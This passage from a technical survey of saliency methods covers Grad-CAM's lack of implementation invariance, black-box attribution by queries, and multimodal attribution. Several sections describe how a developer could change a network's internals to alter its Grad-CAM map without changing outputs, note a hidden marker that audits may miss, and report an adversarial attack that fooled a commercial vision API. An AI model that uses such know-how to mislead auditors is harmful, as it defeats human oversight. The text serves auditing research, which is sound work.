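| Bottom right | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues point out that min-max normalization makes the two maps match in this case. It subtracts the smallest value from every cell and divides by the range, which gives 1, 0.33, 0.33 and 0 for both networks. However, this works only on the values before ReLU. Standard Grad-CAM applies ReLU first, which leaves 4, 0, 0, 0 for one network and 6, 2, 2, 0 for the other, and no later rescaling can make those match.

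Engineers sometimes shift logits on purpose. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) removes a component shared by all the logits before storing a model's output layer at lower precision. This leaves the probabilities unchanged in models that apply softmax directly to the logits. But an auditor who can see the logits can detect the shift, so a stronger example needs two networks whose logits also match.

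### A mirrored feature map

The definitions already given are enough to check the following example, which does not come from a published paper. One CNN ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. A second network is identical except for a fixed layer, just before the pooling, that flips every feature map from left to right. If a 2 × 2 feature map has a 4 at top left and zeros elsewhere, the flipped map has the 4 at top right. Both maps average 1. Pooling passes on only the averages, so the two networks produce the same logits for every image.

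Here, Grad-CAM uses the maps that enter the pooling step. If the class's weight for this feature map is 1, the gradient is 0.25 in every cell of the map in both networks, so the average gradient is also 0.25.

| | Original network | Mirrored network |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map, top row | 4, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Feature map, bottom row | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average, and logit | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM, top row | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
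| Grad-CAM, bottom row | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The original network's map marks the left side of the photograph, and the mirrored network's map marks the right. Min-max normalization can't fix this because both maps contain the same numbers. Explaining the difference between two logits doesn't help either, since the flip moves the evidence for both classes.

Grad-CAM++ and Ablation-CAM give the feature maps the same weights as before, so their heat maps flip too. HiResCAM's map also flips. Its guarantee still holds because the top-right cell did contribute the whole logit, but that cell now represents the top left of the photograph.

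### Why queries cannot recover Grad-CAM

Suppose we run a procedure meant to compute Grad-CAM maps from queries alone on the original network and the mirrored one, using the same photograph. Its first query is the same both times, because it has no information yet about either network. Both networks return the same answer, so the next query is also the same, and so on. The procedure therefore collects the same answers from both networks and must produce the same heat map. The true Grad-CAM maps differ, so its map is wrong for at least one network.

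More queries or full-precision logits would not help. If the procedure makes random choices, it has the same chance of producing any given map for both networks, so its chance of being right is at most 50% for at least one of them.

The same reasoning applies to every method that fails implementation invariance, including AttnLRP. Conversely, any explanation an auditor can compute from queries alone, such as a RISE map made with a fixed set of masks, must be the same for equivalent networks.

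Even an auditor who knows the architecture cannot determine the Grad-CAM map from the network's outputs. Suppose a CNN has one unused feature map, which is always zero. A developer can change its constants so that it is always 1, give it a weight of 8 for the class "cat", and subtract 8 from that class's bias. The architecture and all the logits stay the same, but Grad-CAM ignores the bias and includes the changed feature map. On a 2 × 2 grid, the gradient for that map is 8/4 = 2 in every cell, so the sums change from 4, 0, 0, −2 to 6, 2, 2, 0, as in the earlier table.

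An auditor could train a copy on the original network's outputs and run Grad-CAM on the copy. The resulting map might be close to the original's, since the proof rules out only a procedure that works for every network. But even if the copy's outputs matched perfectly, its internal values might not, and the auditor could not confirm that the maps agreed by querying the original.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives a numerical example of how different internal values can produce the same outputs. It takes a random output layer that turns 32 internal numbers into probabilities for ten classes, recodes those numbers in 100 different ways, and adjusts the layer to compensate. Across 1,000 sets of internal numbers, the probabilities never differed by more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

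Some recodings of this kind would not change the Grad-CAM map. If a network mixes its channels in the same way at every cell and the next layer undoes the mixing, the gradients change to compensate, and the weighted sum stays the same. The map changes when a network moves values between cells or adds constants to the feature maps.

### What queries can recover

Input gradients depend only on the function the network computes, so an auditor can estimate them by changing the pixels slightly and measuring how the output changes. Integrated gradients needs the same measurements at many points. The main obstacle to estimating input gradients is the number of queries required, but an auditor without internal access cannot guarantee a correct Grad-CAM map even with unlimited queries.

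Which gradients an auditor can estimate depends on what the interface returns. If it returns only probabilities, the auditor can't recover the gradient of a single logit, because adding the same function of the input to every logit can change that gradient while leaving the probabilities unchanged. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* raised this problem. The auditor can still recover the gradient of the difference between two logits, because log p_a − log p_b = z_a − z_b.

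Text is harder because a language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Researchers usually compute gradients with respect to these embeddings, which are internal to the model. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026), which explains models of genetic data, acknowledges that attributions computed this way are not implementation invariant.

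Suppose each word's embedding has two numbers, and the gradients for two words are (4, 0) and (0, 3). Ranked by gradient length, the first word comes out higher. A developer could double the first number in every embedding and halve the weights applied to it. The outputs would stay the same, but the gradients would become (2, 0) and (0, 3), so the second word would rank higher. Someone using a text interface can only replace or remove words, not make small changes to their embeddings.

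### Everyday changes that alter the map

The mirror layer proves that no procedure always works, because one exception is enough. Perhaps nobody would add such a layer to a real classifier, which matters for how often an auditor should expect the problem. Some routine changes, though, have a milder effect.

Many CNNs follow each convolution with batch normalization, which after training multiplies each feature map by a fixed number and adds a constant. Engineers can fold this operation into the convolution without changing the network's outputs, but attributions from methods such as LRP can depend on whether it has been folded in. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) studied folding as a way to improve such methods in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*. It generally helped on all the architectures they tested, although the size of the effect depended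 on how they measured quality.

Folding can also change a Grad-CAM map taken from the output of the convolution. Write the normalized feature map as B_k = s_k A_k + t_k, where A_k is the convolution's original output, and let β_k be the average gradient with respect to B_k. By the chain rule, Grad-CAM's weight for A_k is s_k β_k. After folding, the convolution outputs B_k directly, and the weighted sum in each cell becomes:

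Σ_k β_k B_k = Σ_k s_k β_k A_k + Σ_k β_k t_k

The last term is the same in every cell, so folding adds a constant before ReLU. That constant can make blank regions light up or faint ones disappear, but it can't move a hot spot.

### Choosing an earlier layer

In the mirrored network, a user can recover the original map by using the feature maps from just before the flip. A developer can prevent this by flipping the photograph as it enters the network and mirroring every filter and its padding. The feature maps in every layer are then mirror images of the originals, and the logits are still the same.

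The only remaining place to apply Grad-CAM is the input image. There, the map depends only on the function the network computes. But Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole image to get one weight each for the red, green and blue channels, so the map is a recoloured copy of the photograph.

The problem is much less serious for an auditor with full access, who can detect the flip by covering the left side of the photograph and checking which cells of the feature maps change.

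A defender of Grad-CAM could also argue that the comparison is unfair, because the choice of layer is part of the method and the two networks have different layers. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) takes a similar view of its own method, which attributes outputs along a causal graph of the input features. It says implementation invariance means comparing two models "under one shared explanation setup", with the same graph for both.

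Grad-CAM does pass a weaker test of this kind, since two networks get the same heat map if they produce the same feature maps at the chosen layer and compute the same function from there to the logits. But the feature maps are part of the model, so an auditor who has only an interface can't check whether two models share them. With a causal graph, the auditor can keep the graph fixed while swapping one model for another, because it describes the inputs.

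### Explaining the mechanism

A more serious objection is that an explanation of how a network works ought to depend on how it works. Pahde and colleagues write that methods such as LRP explain a prediction as messages passing through the network, so the structure affects the result by design. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the function a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical or numerical details that carry it out. Two networks can compute the same function but differ in their algorithms and in those details.

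A developer who plans to edit the mirrored layer needs to know that the strong activation is at top right. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that good explanations suit the goals of the people who use them, and a mirrored map could suit this developer. The same map would mislead someone who wants to know which part of the photograph led to the answer "cat". Users normally lay a Grad-CAM map over the image, which encourages them to read it as showing the part that led to the answer.

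Auditors who care only about behaviour still have a reason to examine mechanisms. Implementation invariance concerns networks that agree on every input, and no audit can test every input. Two networks may agree on all of an auditor's test images but differ on a rare one, perhaps because one responds to a hidden marker. Inspecting the weights and activations might reveal this before any query happened to include the marker. Grad-CAM is unlikely to help because it explains one image at a time, and the marker would have to be in that image to appear on the map.

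## What can an auditor learn from queries alone?

An auditor can find out which parts of an image a network's output depends on by altering the image, sending it to the network and recording how the score changes. Several methods turn these records into a saliency map. The auditor cannot recover the network's Grad-CAM map from queries alone, because two networks with identical outputs can have different Grad-CAM maps.

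### Occlusion

Occlusion covers one patch of an image at a time and maps how far the class score falls. Selvaraju and colleagues used it to check Grad-CAM, and Gu and colleagues trace it to 2014 work by Zeiler and Fergus. In their test of occlusion, Petsiuk and colleagues slid a 64 × 64 pixel square across a 224 × 224 pixel photograph in steps of 8 pixels. If the square stays inside the photograph, it has 21 × 21 = 441 positions, so one map takes 442 queries, including one for the unaltered photograph.

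Occlusion can miss evidence that has a substitute elsewhere in the image. Suppose the four quarters of a photograph contain a cow's head, its shoulders, its hind legs and some grass. A classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.8 if the head and at least one of the two body quarters are visible, and 0 otherwise. Hiding the head lowers the probability by 0.8. Hiding only the shoulders or only the hind legs changes nothing, because the other body quarter is still visible. Occlusion therefore gives both body quarters a score of zero, the same as the grass, although the classifier needs at least one of them to recognise the cow.

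### RISE

RISE hides many parts of the image at once. It makes N copies of the image I, darkens each with a different random mask M_i, and scores each pixel λ as follows:

S(λ) = 1/(N × E[M]) × Σ_i f(I ⊙ M_i) × M_i(λ)

Here f is the class probability, and I ⊙ M_i is the image after masking. M_i(λ) is 1 if the mask leaves pixel λ visible and 0 if it turns the pixel black. E[M] is the average fraction of the image left visible, which was one half in the tests by Petsiuk's team. The formula estimates the average class probability over all masks that leave pixel λ visible.

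The cow photograph has 16 possible masks if each quarter is either visible or hidden. The head is visible in eight of them, and six of those also show part of the body, so the head scores 6/8 × 0.8 = 0.6. Each body quarter scores 4/8 × 0.8 = 0.4. The grass has no effect on the classifier but still scores 3/8 × 0.8 = 0.3, because three of the eight masks that show it also show the head and part of the body. A RISE score therefore means little by itself, and an auditor should compare it with the scores of other regions.

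A real photograph has far too many possible masks to try them all. Petsiuk and colleagues draw a 7 × 7 grid of random zeros and ones, enlarge it to 256 × 256 pixels with smooth edges, and cut out a 224 × 224 piece at a random position. They avoid masking each pixel independently because small, scattered changes can shift a classifier's score a lot.

They used 4,000 masks per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, and compared the maps with those from three other methods on ImageNet:

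| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE beat Grad-CAM on all four measures without any internal access. The deletion test may favour RISE slightly, since both replace pixels with a constant value, but RISE also won on insertion, which starts from a blurred image. RISE had many more queries than the other two black-box methods. The ranking doesn't hold for every kind of image, as the wafer-map study showed with photographs of manufactured objects.

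RISE can also explain a single word of a caption. Petsiuk's team used the probability of the next word, given the image and the words before it, as the score f. For "A horse and carriage on a city street", they produced separate maps for "horse" and "carriage". The auditor can also ask about a word the model did not choose, if the interface returns its probability.

### LIME

LIME fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one around a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier, including ones that process text or tables. For a photograph, it works in four steps:

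1. Divide the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
2. Make copies with random sets of superpixels greyed out, and query the model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the class probability from which superpixels are visible.

The fit minimises this sum over the altered copies z:

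Σ_z π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²)

Here g is the linear model, z′ lists which superpixels are visible, D is the distance between the copy and the original x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. To keep the explanation readable, LIME limits g to a fixed number of superpixels and uses their coefficients as the attributions.

If all 16 versions of the cow photograph get equal weight, the coefficients are 0.6 for the head, 0.2 for each body quarter and 0 for the grass, with a constant of −0.2. The fitted model correctly predicts 0.8 for the whole photograph, but it predicts 0.4 for the head alone, where the true score is 0. If σ is very small, the original and the four copies with one hidden quarter almost entirely determine the fit. The coefficients then approach the occlusion scores of 0.8 for the head and 0 for everything else, so the choice of σ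 can determine whether the body appears to matter.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fit badly if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and reporting it with the explanation. In 2016, explaining one prediction of the Inception image classifier took them about 10 minutes. Explaining a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 decision trees took less than three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies.

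Superpixels also limit what LIME can find. They tend to follow edges in the image, so they can split a feature such as an outline across several patches. Cai and Wunder (2024) suggest in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* that LIME may then overlook part of the feature or include irrelevant pixels.

The same approach works on prompts. *SMA* (2025) traces which inputs influenced a language model's answer. It sends randomly altered prompts to a closed model, scores how much each answer changes, and fits a linear regression with one coefficient per token.

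### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the theory of how to divide a team's earnings among its members. In an image, the regions are the members and the class score is what they earn. Suppose the auditor starts with everything hidden and reveals the regions in a random order. A region's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when it appears, taken over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i added) − f(S) ]

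The sum runs over every set S of regions that excludes i, where |S| is the number of regions in S and n is the total number of regions.

In the cow photograph, revealing the head raises the score by 0.8 unless it comes before both body quarters. That happens in one third of the orders, so the head's value is 2/3 × 0.8, or about 0.53. Revealing the shoulders raises the score only if they come after the head and before the hind legs. That happens in one sixth of the orders, so the shoulders get about 0.13, and by symmetry the hind legs get the same. The four values add up to 0.8, the difference between the scores for the whole photograph and a blank one.

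| Quarter | Occlusion | RISE | LIME, equal weights | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Shoulders | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Hind legs | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Grass | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

All four columns are correct for the same classifier. They differ because the effect of removing a region depends on which other regions are already missing. An auditor who reports that the shoulders "did not matter" should therefore say which other regions, if any, were already missing when the shoulders were removed.

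With 64 regions, an exact calculation would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ queries, one for each possible set of regions. Auditors sample random orders instead. Each order takes 63 queries, plus two for the blank and complete images that all orders share, so 100 orders take 6,302 queries. According to Gu and colleagues, Kumar and others argued in 2020 that Shapley values also have conceptual problems as measures of importance, especially when features depend on one another.

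### Estimating the input gradient

An auditor can estimate the input gradient by raising one input value slightly, dividing the change in the score by the size of the step, and repeating this for every value. This takes one query per value plus one for the unchanged input. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so the whole gradient takes 150,529 queries. Integrated gradients with 50 points along its path would take about 7.5 million.

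Rounding also causes a problem. In an ordinary image file, each colour value has 256 levels, so the smallest possible step is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the derivative is 0.2, this step changes the score by about 0.0008. An interface that rounds scores to three decimal places could hide that change or exaggerate it.

An approach that needs fewer queries changes every value at once in a random direction. Suppose the score is 3x₁ + x₂, so the gradient is (3, 1). Adding 1 to both values raises the score by 4, and multiplying the direction (1, 1) by this change gives an estimate of (4, 4). Adding 1 to x₁ and subtracting 1 from x₂ raises the score by 2, which gives an estimate of (2, −2). Neither estimate is right by itself, but their average is (3, 1).

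With Gaussian noise z of standard deviation σ, the general formula is:

estimated gradient = 1/(nσ²) × Σ_j [ f(x + z_j) − f(x) ] × z_j

Each random-direction query gives some information about every input value, but also adds noise to every estimate. Cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients measures accuracy. It is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. For an exactly linear score with d input values, n random directions give a similarity of about √(n/(n + d)). On a 224 × 224 colour image, 10,000 directions give about 0.25. Reaching 0.9 would take roughly 640,000, over four times as many queries as changing the values one by one, so random directions save queries only if a rough gradient is good enough.

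These estimates also approximate something slightly different from the model's own gradient. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, prove that a random-direction estimator converges on the average gradient over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad computes the same average if it keeps the signs of the gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes that average as the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. Less noise brings the smoothed model closer to the real one but makes the changes in the score smaller and harder to measure.

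### Tests of gradient estimation

Cai and Wunder's method, GEEX, combines random directions with integrated gradients. For each query, GEEX picks a random point on the line between a baseline image and the real one, adds noise, and records the score. It multiplies each score by the noise that produced it, averages the results, and scales the average by the difference between the image and the baseline. With enough queries, the attributions add up to the difference in score between the two images, as they do for integrated gradients.

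GEEX, RISE and LIME each used 5,000 queries per image. The score is the average fraction of the model's confidence lost as the tester removes the top-ranked pixels, so higher is better. On ImageNet photographs, the tester replaced the removed pixels with either a blurred version of the image or random noise.

| Method on Inception v3 | Access | Blurred filler | Noise filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | White-box | 0.881 | 0.916 |
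| SmoothGrad | White-box | 0.378 | 0.856 |
| GEEX | Black-box | 0.795 | 0.906 |
| RISE | Black-box | 0.766 | 0.870 |
| LIME | Black-box | 0.693 | 0.884 |
| Random order | None | 0.400 | 0.743 |

On these photographs, GEEX was the best black-box method but did worse than integrated gradients, especially with the blurred filler. On handwritten digits, with zero as the filler, it beat integrated gradients by 0.947 to 0.943. A digit has 784 pixels, whereas these photographs have 268,203 input values, so 5,000 queries sample a digit much more thoroughly. Cai and Wunder found that GEEX got closer to integrated gradients on photographs as they added queries.

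Zhang and colleagues estimated gradients by adding noise to one block of the image at a time, which makes the estimates less noisy. They used these estimates in existing gradient methods and tested the resulting saliency maps on 1,000 photographs.

| Network and method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, RISE | 0.133 | 0.603 |
| ResNet-18, integrated gradients, exact | 0.119 | 0.622 |
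| ResNet-18, integrated gradients, estimated | 0.103 | 0.648 |
| ViT-B, RISE | 0.165 | 0.673 |
| ViT-B, integrated gradients, exact | 0.151 | 0.700 |
| ViT-B, integrated gradients, estimated | 0.143 | 0.725 |

The estimated gradients gave better maps than the exact ones, even though the estimates were inaccurate. Without the blocks, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients was 0.114 with 10,000 noisy copies and 0.205 with 100,000. Using small blocks raised it to as much as 0.385. Zhang's team thinks the added noise helped by smoothing the gradient. An auditor could therefore use such a map to find influential regions, but should not treat it as a measurement of the model's gradient.

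The comparison with RISE may also be uneven. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 copies for each gradient and 50 points along the path for integrated gradients. If every point needs its own 1,000 copies, one map takes at least 50,000 queries, compared with 8,000 for RISE.

They also attacked Google's Vision API, a commercial service, using only the labels it returned. With up to 10,000 queries per image, their estimated gradients helped them alter 41 of 50 photographs so that the service misclassified them. The best earlier attack succeeded on 32 with the same limit on how much the image could change. Labels alone can therefore reveal which changes to an image a closed model is sensitive to.

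### Searching for a small set of regions

Gu and colleagues' ranking of 64 image regions outscored Grad-ECLIP on CLIP. They also search for a fixed number of regions, such as 10, that give the highest score when everything else is hidden. In each round, their method, TRACE, tests 32 random sets and makes the regions in the best seven more likely to appear in the next round. Five rounds take about 160 queries. There are about 150 billion ways to choose 10 regions from 64, so the search may miss the best set.

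If the auditor wants all 64 regions ranked, the search continues from this set. A full ranking took about 1,400 to 4,300 queries, depending on the version and the model. On photographs that ResNet-101 classified correctly, the best version of the search had an insertion score of 0.848, compared with 0.622 for RISE and 0.466 for the input gradient. Part of this gap arises because the insertion test favours the search, as it did on CLIP. Gu's team did not include Grad-CAM in this comparison.

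They also tested TRACE on cases where a model that reads images and text had wrongly said whether an object was in a photograph. TRACE looked for 10 regions that would make the model give the correct answer. It succeeded in 255 of 270 cases (94%) for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 (96%) for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Two methods with access to the models' internals succeeded in 68% to 73% of cases.

These results show that a small number of queries can find regions that change an answer. They are weaker evidence about why the model gave the wrong answer, because TRACE searched for any set of regions that produced the right one, and there may be many such sets. In a separate test on 100 photographs, Gu and colleagues compared the four regions TRACE chose when set to select four with the top four it chose when set to select eight. On average, the two lists shared only 43% of their regions, although both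 led to nearly the same insertion score. An auditor who presents one of these sets as "the evidence" may be leaving out others that work about as well.

### Imitation models

An auditor can also train a copy on the closed model's answers to a large collection of images, then run Grad-CAM on the copy. Only the training requires queries, so the auditor can produce more maps without querying the closed model again.

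The copy's map can differ from the original's even if their outputs match everywhere. In practice, the outputs will match only on images like those used for training. Suppose every cow in those images stands on grass. The closed model might rely on the grass while the copy relies on the cow, and their outputs would match on every image. A heat map from the copy would highlight the cow and hide the fault the auditor was looking for.

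Masked images can expose this kind of mismatch. If the auditor hides the grass, the closed model stops answering "cow" but the copy does not. The auditor could train the copy on some masked images and hold others back to check that the two models still agree. The auditor can then use the copy's heat map to choose which regions to test, and query the closed model to find out whether those regions matter.

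Attack experiments suggest that gradients from one network only partly carry over to another. Zhang and colleagues used maps from surrogate networks to design small changes to photographs, then tested the altered photographs on other networks. With exact integrated gradients, the changes fooled ViT-B on 84.9% of photographs but DenseNet-121 on only 45.2%. The surrogates were ordinary classifiers, not trained to imitate the targets, so a good imitation might do better.

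### Unfamiliar images and the choice of filler

A photograph with grey or black patches looks unlike most of a classifier's training images. If the score falls when the auditor greys out a region, the classifier may have lost useful evidence, or it may have reacted to the patch itself. Blurring looks more natural but can remove too little, because, as Petsiuk and colleagues note, a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

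As with the wafer maps, the filler can change which method looks best. In Cai and Wunder's test, RISE beat LIME with the blurred filler but lost to it with noise. SmoothGrad did worse than a random order with one filler and much better with the other. The blurred filler may also have favoured integrated gradients and GEEX, because both used the blurred image as their baseline. An auditor can reduce this problem by repeating the test with several fillers and relying on regions that rank highly each time.

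Some features that influence a classifier have no particular location in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Hiding any one patch leaves the rest of the photograph sepia, so no set of superpixels explains the label. An auditor could test this by changing the colours of the whole image, but would first have to suspect that colour matters.

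### Sampling noise and the cost of queries

Methods that use random masks give a slightly different map each time. In the cow example, the true RISE scores of the shoulders and the grass differ by 0.1. With 100 masks, the standard error of this difference is about 0.07, so the grass would outrank the shoulders in about 7% of runs. With 4,000 masks, the standard error falls to about 0.01. Real photographs have many more regions, and Petsiuk's team found that some RISE maps still had background noise, especially when objects varied in size. An auditor can run the method twice with different masks to see which hot spots are stable.

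| Method | Queries for one map |
|---|---|
| TRACE, one set of regions | About 160 |
| Occlusion, 64-pixel square in steps of 8 | 442 |
| LIME, as tested by Petsiuk and colleagues | 1,000 |
| Search for a full ranking of 64 regions | About 1,400 to 4,300 |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| GEEX | 5,000 |
| Shapley values, 100 random orders of 64 regions | 6,302 |
| Input gradient, one value at a time | 150,529 |

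Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and one partial backward pass, while a RISE map with 8,000 masks needs 8,000 queries. If a service charged one cent per query, each RISE map would cost $80, and maps for 1,000 photographs would cost $80,000. At ten queries per second, each map would take over 13 minutes. An auditor could manage this for a few disputed decisions but not for routine checks of a large test set. With a limited budget, an auditor could use a coarse method on many images and save methods like RISE for cases that look suspicious.

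### Interfaces that return only labels or text

Most of these methods need a number that changes as the image changes. If a classifier returns only its top label, covering one small patch may never change the answer, and occlusion gives zero everywhere. Methods that hide larger parts of the image still work because the label changes more often. Ribeiro and colleagues allow the classifier's output to be a yes or no, and RISE can use the same output, scored as 1 or 0. The resulting map shows which parts of the image keep "cow" as the top label, but little about how confident the classifier was.

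Chatbots add another difficulty because they can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a chatbot identifies a cow in a photograph in 60% of replies, and hiding one region lowers this to 50%. For that difference to equal two standard errors, the auditor needs about 200 replies for each version of the photograph. Testing 64 regions this way takes around 13,000 calls. RISE and LIME don't need repeated queries for each masked image, because a reply scored as 1 for "cow" and 0 otherwise equals, on average, the model's underlying rate for that image. The variation adds noise to the map but doesn't bias it, as long as the replies are independent and the provider doesn't change the model during the test.

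To use longer replies, an auditor also needs a rule for measuring how much two texts differ. Zhang and colleagues tried two rules on GPT-Vision, a closed OpenAI model that returned text. In the first, they asked the model to name a category in a fixed sentence, then measured how far that category was from the correct one in a dictionary-like network of words. In the second, they used an open model to turn the reply and the correct answer into lists of numbers, then compared the lists. The second rule makes the saliency map depend partly on which texts the open model gives similar numbers.

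In one example from Zhang's team, GPT-Vision misjudged which of two cars was slower, and the map highlighted only the car on the left. The team concluded that the model did not understand speed from the image. The map doesn't establish this, because it shows only where changes affected the reply. The team also had no true gradient to check the map against, so the example shows only that the method can run on a text interface.

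Explaining which parts of a long prompt led to a long answer takes even more computation, because the model must write a new reply for every query. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) says perturbation methods require a prohibitive amount of computation for such tasks. It notes that some researchers have used surrogate models or trained language models to break down their own answers, but that these approaches require fine-tuning or internal access. The paper proposes a surrogate that requires neither. A surrogate must still match the closed model on altered inputs before an auditor can rely on its attributions.

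## Why does a model that reads images and text get separate maps?

Grad-CAM adds up one layer's feature maps, so it can only score an input with the same layout as that layer. In a model that answers questions about pictures, that input is the picture. A map over the words of the question has to come from another layer, and two separate maps don't show whether the model relied mainly on the picture, mainly on the question, or on both.

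### Grad-CAM on questions about pictures

Selvaraju and colleagues tried Grad-CAM on visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a photograph. A typical model at the time processed the photograph with a CNN and the question with a recurrent neural network, which reads words one after another. It merged the two results and chose from about 1,000 possible answers. Each answer has its own score, so Grad-CAM can produce a map for any of them.

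One photograph showed a fire hydrant with a yellow cap and a red lower part, and the question was what colour the hydrant was. The map for "red" covered the lower part, the map for "yellow" covered the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. The map changed with the answer, but it covered only the photograph, so it doesn't show which words of the question mattered or how much the question alone pushed the model towards "red".

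Selvaraju's team also compared Grad-CAM with records of where people looked when they answered the same kind of question. Across 1,374 pairs of questions and images, the rank correlation was 0.136, which is weak but better than the zero that random maps would score. This comparison measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

A recurrent network has no feature maps laid out like an image. A backward pass from the answer's score can reach both branches of the model, but the user must choose a layer in each branch and calculate two sets of scores. Many transformers have a similar problem with cross-attention, in which tokens of one kind take in values from tokens of another. Wall and colleagues point out that when words attend to image patches, the attention matrix still has an entry for each patch, but the block's later outputs correspond to the words and have no image layout.

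Other transformers put image patches and words into a single sequence, so one layer holds both and one calculation can score them all. The objection about separate maps therefore applies to Grad-CAM and some model designs, but not to every gradient-based method.

### Two maps on different scales

Software usually rescales a heat map before displaying it, often by dividing it by its own maximum. If the highest score is 0.01 in the photograph and 1 in the question, dividing each map by its own maximum makes both highest scores 1.

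| Map | Highest score | Divided by its own maximum | Divided by the larger maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Question | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the image and text maps are scaled separately, a region in the photograph and a word in the question can both look bright, even if the word's score is 100 times higher. A shared scale shows this difference. Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by activations, so scores from both branches are in units of the logit. The comparison is still only rough, because the sizes of the scores depend on the layer chosen in each branch.

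The same problem can arise when researchers train a network to produce explanations. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues trained one to score the image and text tokens of vision-language models (*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, 2026). Their training objective compared the pattern of predicted scores with the correct pattern, separately for images and text. This comparison is unaffected by the overall size of the scores, so the network could have doubled every image score without penalty. They added a second term to keep the balance between image and text right.

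### Evidence that counts only in combination

Even with a common scale, two maps can fail to show how a model combines its inputs. Let v be 1 if the evidence in the image is present and 0 if it is removed, and define t the same way for the question. One model computes the score v × t, and another computes v + t − 1.

| Input | v × t | v + t − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both present | 1 | 1 |
| Image removed | 0 | 0 |
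| Question removed | 0 | 0 |
| Both removed | 0 | −1 |

With both inputs present, the two models have the same score, and the derivative with respect to each input is 1 in both. Any map that depends only on these values and gradients is therefore the same for both models. Their scores also match when either input is removed alone, and differ only when both are removed.

The interaction term uses all four rows:

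interaction = f(both) − f(image only) − f(question only) + f(neither)

This is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the first model and 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0 for the second. The image adds to the first model's score only if the question is present, but it adds 1 to the second model's score with or without the question.

First derivatives at a single point don't show this difference, but other gradient calculations can. Differentiating the score with respect to v and then t gives 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) mentions an earlier method for CLIP that uses such second derivatives to estimate interactions between image and text. Integrated gradients also distinguishes the two models if its baseline has both inputs missing. It gives each input 0.5 in the first model and 1 in the second, but these values don't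 show that the interaction causes the difference.

### Models that can do without the picture

An auditor needs to know how a model uses each modality, or kind of input, and accuracy may not reveal this. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) describes "unimodal collapse", in which a model built for several kinds of input effectively relies on one. For example, a model might answer every "How many...?" question with "two" because that was the most common answer in its training data. It would often be right without using the picture.

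In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models from 2025 the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Asadi's team also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

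These results show that models can do well on the benchmarks without images, but not that they ignore an image when they have one. Parcalabescu and Frank make a similar point about LXMERT, whose accuracy was 72.5% with both inputs, 31% without the image and 8% without the question. They argue that this reflects the task more than the model, because a question usually reveals at least the type of answer needed.

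In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), deleting a random 75% of the image tokens lowered the accuracy of two open models by only about 3% on yes-or-no questions about which objects were present. The image encoder had already mixed information between patches, so the remaining tokens may still have described most of the picture. The small drop is weak evidence that the models ignored the image.

A separately scaled heat map could mislead an auditor. Suppose a chest X-ray model takes its diagnosis almost entirely from the patient's notes. If the X-ray has even a slight effect on the score, the X-ray's map will still have a bright region, perhaps over the lungs, and the model will appear to have based its diagnosis on the image.

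### Tracing relevance across image and text

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, score words and image patches with the same set of rules. For each attention layer, they multiply every attention weight by its gradient for the chosen answer, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads to get a matrix Ā.

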